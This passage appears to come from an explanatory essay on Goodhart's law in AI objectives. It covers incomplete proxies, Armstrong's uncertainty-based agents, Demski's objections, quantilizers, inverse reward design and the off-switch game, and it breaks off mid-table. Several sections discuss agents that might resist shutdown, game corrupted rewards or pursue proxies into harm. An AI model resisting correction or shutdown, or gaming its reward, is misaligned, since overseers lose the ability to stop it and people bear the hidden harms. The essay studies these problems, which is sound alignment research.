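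The first objection shows that a designer cannot tell from the theorem alone whether a particular proxy will do harm. It doesn't show that the theorem is wrong, because Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell state that a floor must be low enough. As for the second objection, Theorem 2 is about losses that can grow without limit, which are impossible if U has a lower limit. Actual Balance is the better condition for the more ordinary question of whether the agent will make things worse than they are now. But it comes close to assuming the answer, because a designer must already know that running an attribute down to its floor would be worse than the status quo. That is sometimes easy to judge. A platform's owners may be sure that they would not accept the lowest possible community well-being for any amount of revenue, even if they could never write down U.

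Another objection to both papers is that the model assumes lowering one attribute always frees resources for another. In practice, the things people value often rise and fall together. For example, a recommender that makes its users miserable may lose them and the ad revenue they bring in. Lowering well-being would then not raise the proxy, and the proof of Theorem 1 would no longer work. How long such a link lasts depends on what the agent can do, since a more capable recommender might find a way to keep miserable users scrolling.

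### Why the proxy looked good at first

Raising revenue and engagement harms diversity and well-being only when resources run short, so a designer could reasonably choose them as a proxy. Suppose the recommender starts with diversity and well-being at 5 each instead of 7, and revenue and engagement still at 1. The squares add up to 52, below the limit of 100, so the agent can raise revenue and engagement to 5 each without lowering the other two. The proxy rises from 2 to 10 and the true value from 12 to 20, an increase of 8 in both. A designer who tested the proxy over this range would find no fault in it. Once the limit is reached, the agent can raise the proxy further only by reducing diversity and well-being, and the true value falls to 14.14.

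In a well-known story that illustrates the same point, officials judged Soviet factories by how many nails they made. Adding a machine increases the number of nails without changing their size, so the count is a good guide to whether to buy machines. A smaller mould also increases the number, but it makes each nail smaller. If the factory starts out making giant, useless nails, a smaller mould improves both number and size. Once the nails are a sensible size, shrinking the mould further produces more nails, but they are worth less.

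Most organisations have already made the easy improvements, because hardly anyone objects to a change that improves one thing without harming another. They therefore tend to be near the Pareto frontier, where improving one measure makes something else worse. Improving a measure they had been neglecting can still help overall for a while, as in the first half of the recommender's path from 1 and 7.

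### Limiting side effects

The direct solution would be to include everything that matters in the objective, but *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) argues that for a sufficiently capable agent this would take an astronomical amount of information. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell study two remedies that leave the proxy incomplete. For both remedies, they assume that the condition of Theorem 2 holds and that U and C are smooth, with returns that do not increase and costs that do not fall as an attribute grows.

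Their first remedy is to require the agent to keep every attribute the proxy omits at its starting value. The designer sets the proxy V equal to the true utility U with those attributes fixed at their starting values. V then equals U in every state the agent can reach, so any gain in V is an equal gain in U.

How much this gains depends on how many resources are unused at the start. If the recommender starts with diversity and well-being at 5, the agent raises revenue and engagement to 5 and stops at the best possible state, with a value of 20. If diversity and well-being start at 7, resources are already fully used, so the agent can do nothing useful and the value stays at 16.

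The harder condition is that the agent must leave alone attributes that nobody has listed. Researchers have tried to do this by penalising broad changes to the world. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes how these penalties developed. Relative reachability penalises actions that make desirable states harder to reach. Attainable utility preservation penalises actions that greatly change how well the agent could pursue a range of auxiliary goals. The paper's own method adjusts the strength of such a penalty while the agent is working, and offers guarantees about how often the agent breaks the limit. These methods rely on the idea that an action with large effects on many auxiliary goals probably has a large effect on the true one. An action that harms only one unlisted attribute, and none of the auxiliary goals, could still go unpenalised.

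### Changing the proxy along the way

The second remedy lets a person inspect the world at regular intervals and then keep the proxy, replace it or switch the agent off. This guarantees nothing if the agent can be arbitrarily wasteful, because it might destroy a huge amount of diversity for a tiny gain in revenue before the first inspection. The best policy in that worst case is to switch it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an efficient agent, which lowers an attribute missing from the proxy only as far as it must to achieve its gains in the proxy.

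With an efficient agent, the person should choose a proxy that mentions the attributes with the highest sensitivities at that moment. Resources then move from attributes where they add less value to attributes where they add more, so small enough steps increase U. In the recommender example with starting values of 1 and 7, this means using revenue and engagement as the proxy until all four attributes reach 5, then switching the agent off.

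The agent must also act slowly enough for the person to respond. If revenue and engagement rose from 1 to 7 between two inspections, diversity and well-being would fall from 7 to 1. The true value would be 16 at both inspections, and the person would miss the point between them where it was 20.

Even when these conditions hold, the method can stop before reaching the best state. If the proxy can include two attributes, improvement is no longer guaranteed once the three most sensitive attributes are equally sensitive. For example, suppose three attributes are at 3 and the fourth is at 8.54. The total is 17.54, and no choice of two attributes guarantees an improvement, even though a total of 20 is possible.

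Combining the remedies solves this. The person picks the most and the least sensitive attributes for the proxy, and the agent holds all the others fixed. From the state just described, the agent first evens out a 3 and the 8.54, which brings both to 6.40 and the total to 18.8. It then evens out a 6.40 and a 3, which brings both to 5 and the total to 19.4. Evening out the remaining 6.40 and 3 brings the total to 20. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, under their assumptions, this procedure always converges to the best state.

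Neth doubts that anyone could carry it out. The person must be able to measure every attribute, because any of them may have to enter the proxy, and must know the sensitivities, which depend on U. Someone who could do all this might not need a proxy. This problem is serious when the missing attributes cannot be measured, but less so when the difficulty is writing everything down, which is the reason Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give for incomplete proxies. A person may be able to tell that diversity now matters more than extra clicks without having a formula that covers every possible state.

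Neth suggests a less demanding rule of stopping the agent when things start getting worse and then looking for a better proxy. The person then needs to know only whether U is rising or falling. Even that can be difficult, because the harm may appear late or have some other cause, such as a natural disaster. Both this rule and the changing proxy also require the agent to let people switch it off or change its objective. An agent that knows its objective is incomplete may have a reason to let them, but one that treats V as final may not.

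## An agent that knows its objective is incomplete

Designers who cannot list everything people value may still know roughly how much their list leaves out. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, argues in *Using expected utility for Good(hart)* (2018) that an agent can maximise expected value and still avoid much of the damage from Goodhart's law if its objective includes this kind of knowledge.

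Armstrong's example has 1,005 variables, all starting at zero. Humans care about five that the agent can identify. They also care about 100 of the other 1,000, but the agent doesn't know which 100. The agent has a budget of 1,000, and each variable equals the square root of what the agent invests in it.

### Three objectives for the same agent

The simplest proxy is the mean of the five known variables. The agent invests 200 in each, which brings each one to √200, or about 14.1. It leaves the other 1,000 variables at zero, as the theorem on omitted attributes predicts.

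The second objective is the mean of all 105 variables that humans care about. The agent can't compute this mean, but it can compute what to expect. Each unidentified variable has a one-in-ten chance of mattering, so the expected mean is

(sum of the 5 known variables + 0.1 × sum of the 1,000 others) / 105

Bringing a variable to x uses x² of the budget, so a further small increase uses 2x per unit. As in the household's budget, the best allocation makes the chance that a variable matters, divided by 2x, equal for every variable. The known variables therefore end up ten times as high as the others. If the others are at x, the total used is 5 × (10x)² + 1,000x² = 1,500x². A budget of 1,000 gives x = 0.82, and the known variables reach 8.2.

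The third objective is the lowest value among the 105 variables that humans care about. The agent now brings all 1,005 variables to the same level, just under 1. Leaving one unidentified variable at zero would free enough money to raise the rest by about 0.05%, but with a 10% risk of reducing the objective to zero.

| Objective | Known variables | Other variables | Mean of the 105 | Minimum of the 105 |
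|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the 5 known | 14.1 | 0 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Expected mean of the 105 | 8.2 | 0.82 | 1.17 | 0.82 |
| Expected minimum of the 105 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The first objective gives the worst result whether humans really want a high mean or a high minimum.

### When some variables are expensive

Armstrong then makes between 1 and 99 of the unidentified variables "stiff", meaning they need 40 times as much investment to reach the same value. However, the results in the post fit a larger handicap, in which a stiff variable reaches only a fortieth of the value for the same investment, and so needs 1,600 times as much investment to reach the same value.

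An agent that maximises the expected mean almost entirely neglects the stiff variables. It holds them at 1/1,600 of the level of the other unidentified variables, or at 1/40 if they need only 40 times the resources. Humans probably care about some of the stiff variables, but the agent can raise the mean more by putting its resources into others.

Under the expected minimum, the agent's choice depends on how many variables are stiff. Let p be the chance that humans care about none of them. If the agent holds the stiff variables at y and everything else at a higher level x, the expected minimum is px + (1 − p)y. With the 1,600-fold cost, the best levels are:

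| Stiff variables | Chance that none of them matters | Level of the others | Level of the stiff ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0.99 | 0.07 |
| 20 | 12% | 0.61 | 0.14 |
| 40 | 1.4% | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 99 | Almost 0 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

With one stiff variable, the agent mostly gambles that humans don't care about it. With 40, it is nearly certain that they care about at least one, so it keeps all the variables level. (If stiff variables cost only 40 times as much, it would keep them all level from the start.)

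The second and third agents have the same beliefs about what humans value. They behave differently because a mean lets a gain in one variable offset a loss in another, while a minimum doesn't. The second agent spreads its budget only because the square root gives diminishing returns. Without diminishing returns, it would put everything into the known variables, just as it would if it didn't know about the other 100.

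Armstrong makes a similar point in *When Goodharting is optimal* (2019), about a robot that earns reward for each turn it spends in one of two squares but doesn't know which. Suppose it thinks there is a 60% chance that the left square is the correct one, and it can never find out. It should always stay on the left, because each turn there earns 0.6 on average, compared with 0.4 on the right. This is the best the robot can do, even though it looks like blind pursuit of a proxy. If the reward were instead the square root of the number of turns spent in the correct square, the robot should spend about 69 turns out of 100 on the left and 31 on the right. Armstrong concludes that people who dislike the extreme behaviour usually know something about the true reward that they haven't managed to write down.

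The designer in the 1,005-variable example also knows a lot. Armstrong admits that somebody has to supply the list of 1,000 candidates, and that the method needs more work if the agent can't tell whether humans want a variable high or low. When a commenter asked about other agents who divert the investment for their own purposes, Armstrong replied that the model doesn't really deal with them.

### Learning how much is missing

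Armstrong (2019), in *Defeating Goodhart and the "closest unblocked strategy" problem*, suggests how an agent might estimate what its designers have left out. The closest unblocked strategy problem arises when a designer forbids one harmful plan and the agent switches to the most similar plan still allowed. For example, a robot loses one point for every turn before it reaches a flag. After its designers add a penalty of 100 for running over a baby, it steers around the baby and crushes some vases.

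Armstrong would have the robot treat the baby as an example of the things people value. From other labelled examples, it might learn that people value about one object in six, at 10 points each. A nine-turn route over two unfamiliar objects then has an expected score of −9 − 10 × 2/6, or about −12.3, the best of any route in Armstrong's example.

The designers may also underestimate how many of the objects they value. Suppose they first say one in twelve, then one in nine after some breakages, then one in six, although in hindsight they would say one in three. A robot that notices the direction of these corrections can adopt the one-in-three estimate immediately. The route over two objects then scores −15.7, so the robot takes a route over only one.

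The computer engineer Wei Dai objected that an agent which stays unsure forever might waste enormous resources on things people might value but don't. The minimum objective can be very wasteful. With 99 stiff variables, the agent spends over 99% of its budget on them, although humans care about only ten or so. Armstrong accepted this loss but thought it could be worth bearing to avoid the likely failure of maximising the wrong thing, especially if extra resources add less and less to human values.

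Wei Dai also doubted that uncertainty would be the main safeguard. He argued that people would need to be able to switch the agent off before it used up too many resources, and that an agent with a fixed but vague objective might resist being switched off or hinder people's attempts to clarify their own values. Armstrong replied that this was one of several lines of research, and that other lines might uncover people's actual values.

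### Knowing only that the proxy misleads

In *All I know is Goodhart* (2019), Armstrong asks what an agent can do if it knows only that maximising its proxy is harmful. Write the true objective as U = V + W, where W is everything the proxy gets wrong. For any policy π, the expected true value is

V(π) + E[W(π)]

If the agent's beliefs about W are symmetric around zero, so that it considers any error W as likely as the opposite error −W, then E[W(π)] is zero for every policy. The agent therefore maximises V as it would if V were the true goal, however uncertain it is about W.

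Now suppose the agent learns that maximising V is worse than some default, such as carrying on as before. Let π₀ be the default and π* the policy with the highest V. The new information is that U(π*) < U(π₀). Substituting V + W for U and rearranging gives

W(π₀) − W(π*) > V(π*) − V(π₀) ≥ 0

The right-hand side can't be negative, because no policy has a higher V than π*. If an error W satisfies this condition, −W fails it, so the remaining errors no longer cancel and their average, W′, is generally not zero. The agent now maximises V + W′.

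For example, suppose a nail factory measures its output by counting straight pieces of metal. It has three policies, and the error for unlimited expansion is equally likely to be +20 or −20:

| Policy | V | W | Expected U at first | Expected U after learning that maximising V is harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on as before | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Expand cautiously | 6 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Expand without limit | 10 | +20 or −20 | 10 | −10 |

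At first the agent chooses unlimited expansion. Once it learns that this is worse than the default, it can rule out the error of +20, and it chooses cautious expansion. Armstrong notes that the condition is stricter for more powerful agents. If unlimited expansion could raise V by 1,000 instead of 10, the agent would learn that the error at that policy is more than 1,000 worse than at the default.

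A commenter objected that this knowledge constrains the agent very little, because it can switch to a different extreme policy. Armstrong agreed that "you can't get too much work from a single bit of information." Suppose there is a second way to expand without limit, with V = 9.9 and its own error of +20 or −20. If the two errors are unrelated, the agent has learned nothing about the second one. It still expects 9.9, so it prefers this policy to cautious expansion and has a 50% chance of ending up at −10.1. If the agent believes that the two errors always have the same sign, it avoids both policies. The result therefore depends on the agent's beliefs about how errors at different policies are related, which it can't learn from the single fact.

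Another commenter pointed out that an agent may not know when to stop, even with fairly detailed knowledge. As in the recommender example, optimising a proxy may do good until resources run short and then do harm. An agent that knows its proxy lacks a single linear term still can't find the stopping point unless it knows how large the resources are and how much the missing term matters.

A more recent paper, *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026), proposes weakening the training updates wherever the proxy reward is likely to be far from the true one. This requires the agent not only to know that the proxy has errors but also to recognise the situations in which they are large.

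If the true goal is U = V + W, where V is the proxy, its mirror image is V − W, which equals 2V − U. Where maximising V is bad for U, it is extremely good for the mirror image. In *The reverse Goodhart problem*, Armstrong argues that people who expect a proxy to do harm must therefore know something specific about human values. Optimising a proxy can also benefit the true goal. Someone who wants to raise average welfare, for instance, might use the welfare of the worst-off person as a proxy and find that the average rises faster than the proxy.

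Several commenters replied that the mirror image is an artificial goal, since it contains the proxy by construction. One pointed out that powerful optimisation moves the world into conditions nobody has seen. National income and human flourishing may be correlated in ordinary conditions, but that alone is no reason to expect them to stay correlated in extreme ones. There is a reason to expect this of national income and "twice national income minus flourishing", because the first is part of the second. On this view, people expect optimising a proxy to do harm mainly because most proxies are linked to the true goal only by a past correlation, which can be so even if human values aren't peculiar.

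### Demski's objections

Abram Demski, another AI alignment researcher, replied to Armstrong in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* (2019). Demski asks why it should be safe to maximise a weighted average of several nearly right objectives if it is dangerous to maximise one. The average is also a nearly right objective. It may withstand more optimisation than any of its components, but Demski sees no reason to think it would withstand unlimited optimisation.

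Uncertainty gives an agent some reason to hedge, but not always enough. Suppose an agent gives equal weight to three possible objectives, and the third is the true one.

| Option | First objective | Second objective | Third objective (true) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compromise | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Sacrifice the third | 10 | 10 | 0 | 6.7 |

The agent sacrifices the true objective because the other two have more combined weight. Suppose every objective runs from 0 to 1, and options exist that fully satisfy any one of them. If the true objective has weight w, an option that satisfies only that objective scores w, while an option that satisfies all the others at its expense scores 1 − w. The true objective is therefore guaranteed not to fall to zero only if w is above 1/2.

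Demski admits that this is a worst case. Plausible objectives usually overlap, since each has to fit the same evidence about what people want. But a powerful search finds options far from anything in that evidence, where the objectives' scores differ most. Some of these options will score very highly on most of the objectives and terribly on one.

A commenter on Demski's post thought that mixing objectives could still help when the designer is unsure what causes what. An agent that can't tell whether people want endorphins or a satisfying life might choose real happiness, because that produces endorphins too. Demski replied with the example of an agent that thinks it's equally likely that it should make paperclips or staples. A device that works as both would satisfy both objectives, but if it takes more than twice the metal, the agent does better by making only paperclips or only staples.

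Demski also questions the agent's probabilities. An agent is calibrated if no systematic correction would improve its estimates. If options it values above 0.99 turn out to be worth 0.5 on average, it is badly calibrated and should lower its estimates for such options. Shrinking noisy estimates removes predictable disappointment only when the prior is right, and an agent with a wrong prior can keep being disappointed in the same way even as it learns. Demski thinks calibrated learning handles regressional Goodhart better than Bayesian learning does. Neither helps much with extreme options, because the agent has rarely seen how they turn out.

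Many guarantees for Bayesian methods also need realizability, which means that the agent's list of possibilities includes the truth. Demski doubts that this will generally be the case, because the agent is a small part of a world far more complicated than any model it can hold. When the assumption fails, more evidence may not help. Suppose an agent believes that a fair coin lands heads either 40% or 60% of the time. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 60% by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. After 100 tosses, heads and tails typically differ by about ten, which makes the agent 98% sure of one of its two wrong answers. With more tosses, it can become just as sure of the other.

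### What Armstrong conceded

Armstrong agreed that realizability is necessary, but proposed to secure it by defining the correct preferences as whatever a specified process constructs from human behaviour and some assumptions about how to interpret it. If the set of possible objectives includes everything the process could produce, it includes the correct one. The set would have to be very large, and Demski preferred methods that don't require realizability, partly because humans may not have an exact objective for any process to recover.

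Armstrong also argued that the agent needn't foresee every problem if it has an objective that would give a low score to any problem that came up. Similarly, a commenter suggested that the true objective needn't be on the agent's list, as long as some objective on the list would give a low score to everything that the true one would. But in the table above, the third objective gives the second option a low score, and the agent chooses that option anyway.

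Armstrong replied that the 1/2 threshold for weights applies only if value is roughly proportional to resources. If losing a key variable is disastrous, a small weight can be enough. If the third objective gave the second option −100 instead of 0, that option's average would fall to −26.7 and the agent would choose the compromise. The minimum in the 1,005-variable example is based on the same idea. Armstrong says a smoother function that still puts most weight on the lowest variables would also work.

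Demski wasn't sure about building in that assumption, but didn't think that sacrificing one objective for others was inevitable. An agent could multiply the possible objectives, using their weights as exponents, instead of averaging them. The compromise would then score 6 and the sacrifice 0, although Demski expected this rule to have its own problems.

The two agreed that extra information about human values can reduce the effects of Goodhart's law, but not on whether it could remove the problem entirely. Another commenter expected an uncertain agent to ask its overseers before doing anything controversial. Demski replied that asking has downsides, so the agent will eventually stop and put all its effort into maximising whatever mixture of possible objectives is left. Armstrong's examples show that an agent can behave cautiously while maximising expected value, but not that an agent with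 a realistic prior would, because in each example Armstrong chose a set of possibilities that contained the truth.

### Choosing at random from good options

Demski thought any solution to Goodhart's law should explain why quantilizers seem to help. Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed these agents in a 2016 workshop paper, and MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises the idea. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution of ordinary options, such as the actions a person might take, weighted by how likely the person is to take them. It ranks the options by the proxy V, keeps the top fraction q, and picks one at random. If q is 1, it imitates the person. As q approaches zero, it gets closer to maximising V over the options the person might have chosen.

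Let D(a) be the probability of action a under the base distribution, and Q(a) its probability under the quantilizer. The actions in the top fraction have a total probability of q under D, so the quantilizer divides their probabilities by q to make them add up to 1. It gives every other action a probability of zero. (An action on the borderline gets whatever probability is left over.) So for every action,

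Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q

Now let c(a) be the hidden harm of an action, which is never negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

Σ Q(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ D(a) c(a)

The left-hand side is the quantilizer's expected harm, and the sum on the right is the expected harm of an ordinary action. On average, a quantilizer that picks from the top 10% therefore does at most ten times the ordinary harm, and one that picks from the top 1% does at most a hundred times the ordinary harm.

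Suppose one ordinary action in 1,000 causes a disaster that does 1,000 units of harm, so an ordinary action chosen at random has an expected harm of 1. If the disastrous action has the highest proxy value, a maximiser always chooses it and does 1,000 units of harm. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 chooses it once in 100 tries on average, for an expected harm of 10.

The bound holds without any knowledge of which actions are harmful, and no other rule gives a better guarantee of this kind. A rule that makes some action more than 1/q times as likely as usual would cause more than 1/q times the usual harm if all the harm lay in that action. A limit on KL divergence is much weaker. In the earlier example of a failed KL penalty, a policy with a tiny divergence made rare responses ten million times as likely.

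The designer still has to choose q. Suppose the proxy values of ordinary actions follow a standard normal distribution, and these actions cause an average of 0.05 in hidden harm. An action's true value is its proxy value minus its hidden harm.

| Fraction q | Average V | Largest possible expected harm | Guaranteed true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.05 | −0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
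| 0.1 | 1.75 | 0.50 | 1.25 |
| 0.01 | 2.67 | 5.00 | −2.33 |

A q of about 10% gives the best guarantee. If the ordinary harm were only 0.005, the best q would be about 1.4%. This appeals to Demski because a designer with a more accurate proxy can safely optimise harder. But a designer who can see only V sees it improve with every reduction of q in the table. Demski and Garrabrant warn in *Embedded Agency* (2019) that lowering q may seem to improve performance until the agent suddenly fails, and they ask how anyone would estimate the ordinary harm or find a base distribution they could trust.

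*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) applies the same idea to false rewards. In one example, a robot can settle in any state, but a few states report more reward than they give. Suppose true rewards are evenly spread between 0 and 1, and 1% of states report false ones. A robot that picks at random among the states reporting at least 0.9 has at most about a 10% chance of landing in a false one, so its true reward averages at least about 0.81. A robot that maximises reported reward could choose a false state and get no true reward.

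*Privacy Without Regret* (2026) adds randomness to best-of-n selection, which picks the highest-scoring of n answers from a language model. If the reward errors are normally distributed, the average error of the chosen answer then approaches a fixed limit as n grows, whereas it would grow without bound if no randomness were added.

### What the bound leaves out

The bound on harm assumes that the proxy never seriously underrates an action. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) describes a case where this assumption fails. Suppose half of all ordinary actions are better than their proxy values suggest by 1,000, and half are worse by 1,000. For a person who acts normally, these errors balance out. But if the worse half happen to have the higher proxy values, a quantilizer might keep only those actions and lose 1,000 every time.

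Carey proves that if hidden benefits and hidden harms can both be unlimited, only exact imitation gives any guarantee. If the harms are limited but the benefits aren't, either imitation or full maximisation gives the best guarantee, and a quantilizer between the two gives a worse one.

Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks, using recordings of people playing. In one, a robot had to hop forward, and the proxy was how far it leaned forward. An agent trained to maximise the proxy leaned over and fell. In all three tasks, the quantilizers got a better true score than the maximiser. Compared with plain imitation, a quantilizer that copied the top 1% of recordings did clearly better at hopping, but the quantilizers did somewhat worse at driving a car up a hill and playing video pinball. Only the pinball task met the conditions of Taylor's guarantee, so the theory predicted poorly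 where the method would help. The quantilizers were also only approximate, because Carey trained them on a limited number of recordings.

A quantilizer needs a base distribution instead of the list of possible goals that Armstrong's agents need. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* suggests getting one from a generative model and sampling only outputs that meet some condition. A generative model is a program that produces new examples resembling its training data. The samples are then only as safe as the model's ordinary outputs.

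The bound also applies to what a quantilizer builds. *Embedded Agency* objects that a quantilizer has no special reason to make its successors quantilizers too. MIRI answers that a quantilizer will rarely hand its decisions to a maximiser if people rarely do. If one ordinary action in a million would build a dangerous maximiser, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of building one with each decision. This is much less reassuring if the agent makes thousands of decisions a day than if it makes only one.

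Repeated decisions can also weaken the guarantee. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 can make any one action ten times as likely, so over six decisions it can make a particular sequence a million times as likely. If the harm from each decision doesn't depend on the others, this doesn't matter, because the bounds on the individual decisions add up to a bound on the total. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to long sequences of decisions under an assumption of this kind, and shows that finding the policy is not fundamentally harder than ordinary optimisation. But some harms come only from a combination of steps. A trading program might make a thousand purchases that are each harmless but together corner a market, and a bound on each purchase would not prevent that.

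## A robot that treats its reward function as evidence

A quantilizer stays close to ordinary behaviour because nobody knows where its proxy goes wrong. Sometimes, though, the way the designer worked gives a good idea of where that might be. Someone who writes a reward function usually tries it in a few environments and keeps it if the robot behaves well there. The reward function is then strong evidence of how the designer values the things in those environments, and almost no evidence about anything else. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) built an agent that treats the proxy V as an observation about the true reward U, and works out which true rewards would have made V a sensible choice in the environments where the designer tested it.

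In the paper's example, an engineer called Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. She tests it on grass and dirt, but it later encounters lava. Alice never thought about lava, so a robot that takes her reward function literally may drive straight through it.

### From the proxy to a posterior

The method describes each route by a list of features, such as the number of grass squares it crosses, and assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of them. Write w̃ for the weights the designer wrote, w for a candidate set of true weights, and M̃ for the training environment. Let φ̃ be the average features of the routes the robot takes in M̃ when it follows w̃. The true value of that behaviour is then w·φ̃, which means multiplying each feature by its true weight and adding up. The likelihood of the designer's choice is

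P(w̃ given w, M̃) = exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w)

The number β measures how good the designer is at choosing rewards. At β = 0 the choice is random, and at a high β the designer nearly always picks a reward that produces the best training behaviour. Bayes' rule turns this into a posterior, the updated probabilities after seeing the evidence:

P(w given w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w)

Here P(w) is the prior and ∝ means "proportional to". The normalising term Z(w) adds up exp(β w·φ̃) over every reward function the designer could have written, each with its own φ̃, so that the likelihoods sum to 1.

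To compute Z(w) exactly, a program would have to solve a planning problem for each of those reward functions, and there are usually infinitely many. It can't ignore Z(w) either, because Z(w) differs from one candidate to the next and so doesn't cancel when candidates are compared, unlike the unknown constant in most Bayesian calculations.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations. One uses a limited sample of possible proxies. The other replaces Z(w) with a sum over possible routes, which amounts to pretending that the designer demonstrated the training behaviour β times. The agent then infers the reward from these demonstrations, a method known as inverse reinforcement learning.

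### Why the lava stays uncertain

A small example shows how the posterior treats familiar and unfamiliar terrain. Suppose every square adds −1 to a route's true value. Each grass square adds a further 0 or −3, and each lava square adds a further −20, 0 or +20. The six combinations of grass and lava values are equally likely at first. The training map has a direct route of four squares, two of them grass, and a dirt route of six squares. The designer writes −3 for grass and leaves lava at 0, so the robot takes the dirt route.

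Let β = 1, and suppose the designer could have written any of the same six combinations. Three of them lead to the dirt route and three to the grass route. If the true weight of grass is −3, the dirt route is worth −6 and the grass route −10, so the likelihood of the designer's choice is

e⁻⁶ / (3e⁻⁶ + 3e⁻¹⁰) = 0.327

If grass does no harm, the grass route is worth −4 and the likelihood is only 0.040. The weight of lava does not affect either calculation, because neither route crosses lava.

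| True weight | Before | After, with β = 1 | After, with β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grass −3 | 50% | 89% | 99.8% |
| Grass 0 | 50% | 11% | 0.2% |
| Lava −20 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Lava 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Lava +20 | 33% | 33% | 33% |

If the designer is more competent, the robot becomes more certain about grass but not about lava. If the training map had included a shortcut across lava and the robot had taken it, the same reward function would have been strong evidence that lava is not harmful. The robot therefore has to know where its designer tested the reward function.

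### Planning for the worst plausible reward

On a new map, the robot can take a direct route of four squares, one of them lava, or a detour of six dirt squares. The direct route is worth −24, −4 or 16, depending on the weight of lava, and averages −4. The detour is worth −6. A robot that maximises expected reward therefore crosses the lava, just as a robot with the literal reward would. Averaging cancels the uncertainty, as it did for Armstrong's agent with symmetric beliefs about its errors.

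Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead draw a sample of weights from the posterior and pick the route with the best worst case. The direct route could be worth −24, so the robot takes the detour. The designer has to add this cautious rule, because it does not come from the posterior.

One version of the rule finds the worst sampled weights for the route as a whole, and another finds the worst weights separately at each step. The step-by-step version is more pessimistic but proved much more robust. For each bad terrain, it needs only one sample that makes that terrain look bad, whereas the whole-route version needs a single sample that makes every bad terrain look bad.

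Worst-case planning also needs a reference point. Suppose two true rewards remain possible. Route A scores 10 under the first and 2 under the second, while route B scores 3 under both, so the robot picks B for its better worst case. Adding 5 to every route's score under the second reward doesn't change which route scores higher under that reward. But A now scores 10 or 7 and B scores 3 or 8, so the robot switches to A. In the experiments, measuring rewards against the average features of the training behaviour worked best. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect the right reference point to depend on the situation.

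### The Lavaland experiment

They tested the method on grid maps called Lavaland. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, apart from the target. The test maps were 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass. They measured the share of runs in which the robot entered a lava square, and compared a robot that followed the proxy literally with robots that used inverse reward design and worst-case planning.

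In the two simpler conditions, the robot received labels for the terrain. In one, lava had its own label, which never appeared in training. In the other, two sensors labelled the terrain and always agreed in training, but in the test one labelled lava as grass and the other labelled it as the target. The designer's reward might depend on either sensor, so the posterior gave weight to both possibilities, and the cautious robot headed for a target that both sensors labelled as the target.

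In the two harder conditions, the robot received 50 numbers for each square instead of a label, and nothing marked lava as a separate category. The designer gave the target a reward of 1, dirt 0.1 and grass −0.2. In one condition, a linear formula fitted to 1,000 examples predicted these rewards directly from the numbers. In the other, a classifier first sorted each square into one of the three known terrains. Either method could give lava an arbitrary reward.

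The paper gives the rates only in a bar chart. The robots using inverse reward design entered lava less often than the literal robot, and avoided it reliably in the simpler conditions. They did about as well with the linear formula. The classifier made the task much harder for every method, because it was fairly likely to mistake at least one lava square for the target.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues list several limits. A worst-case planner avoids everything unfamiliar, even a giant pot of gold. The prior must include something close to the true reward, which may be impossible if, for example, the reward has to be a linear function of the squares' colours. The likelihood assumes that designers' mistakes are unsystematic. The study used no human designers. The researchers expected the posterior to be most useful for deciding when to ask the designer a question.

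### Why an uncertain robot accepts an off switch

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a very simple form of asking. A robot can act immediately, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for a human to allow it or press the off switch. The action's true value is U, and the value of being off is 0. The robot tries to maximise U without knowing its value.

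Suppose the robot thinks there is a 60% chance that U is 10 and a 40% chance that it is −10. Acting immediately is worth 2 on average. Waiting is worth 6, because a rational human who knows U allows the good action and stops the bad one. In general, the gain from waiting is

E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

The robot's expected gain from letting the human stop it is never negative, and is positive whenever the robot thinks U could be either above or below zero. The robot lets the human stop it for the same reason a decision-maker accepts free information.

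The gain from waiting shrinks if the human makes mistakes. If the human chooses wrongly with probability e, waiting is worth 6 − 10e, so the robot should wait only if e is below 40%. A robot that is 95% sure the action is good should wait only if e is below 5%. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and should not let the toddler switch it off.

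They also derive the gain for a robot whose belief about U is normal, with mean μ and variance σ². Let π(U) be the probability that the human allows an action worth U, and π′(U) its slope. The gain from waiting is

σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × P(override)

An override is a decision that goes against the robot's best guess. The first term is large when the robot is very uncertain and the human's choice depends strongly on U. The second term is the loss that overrides would cause if they came at random. A robot that is certain has σ = 0, so it gains nothing by waiting and loses whenever the human might override it. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) similarly proves that if the human is not fully rational, the robot keeps its off switch only if it is uncertain.

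Making a robot more uncertain than the evidence warrants strengthens its incentive to wait but makes it less useful. The loss of usefulness is larger when the robot has more actions to choose from.

The game also assumes that the human knows everything the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption. In their example, an assistant has code for deleting a person's files. The person knows which version of the operating system the computer runs, and the assistant knows which version the code suits. The four combinations are equally likely:

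| Operating system | Value of running old code | Value of running new code |
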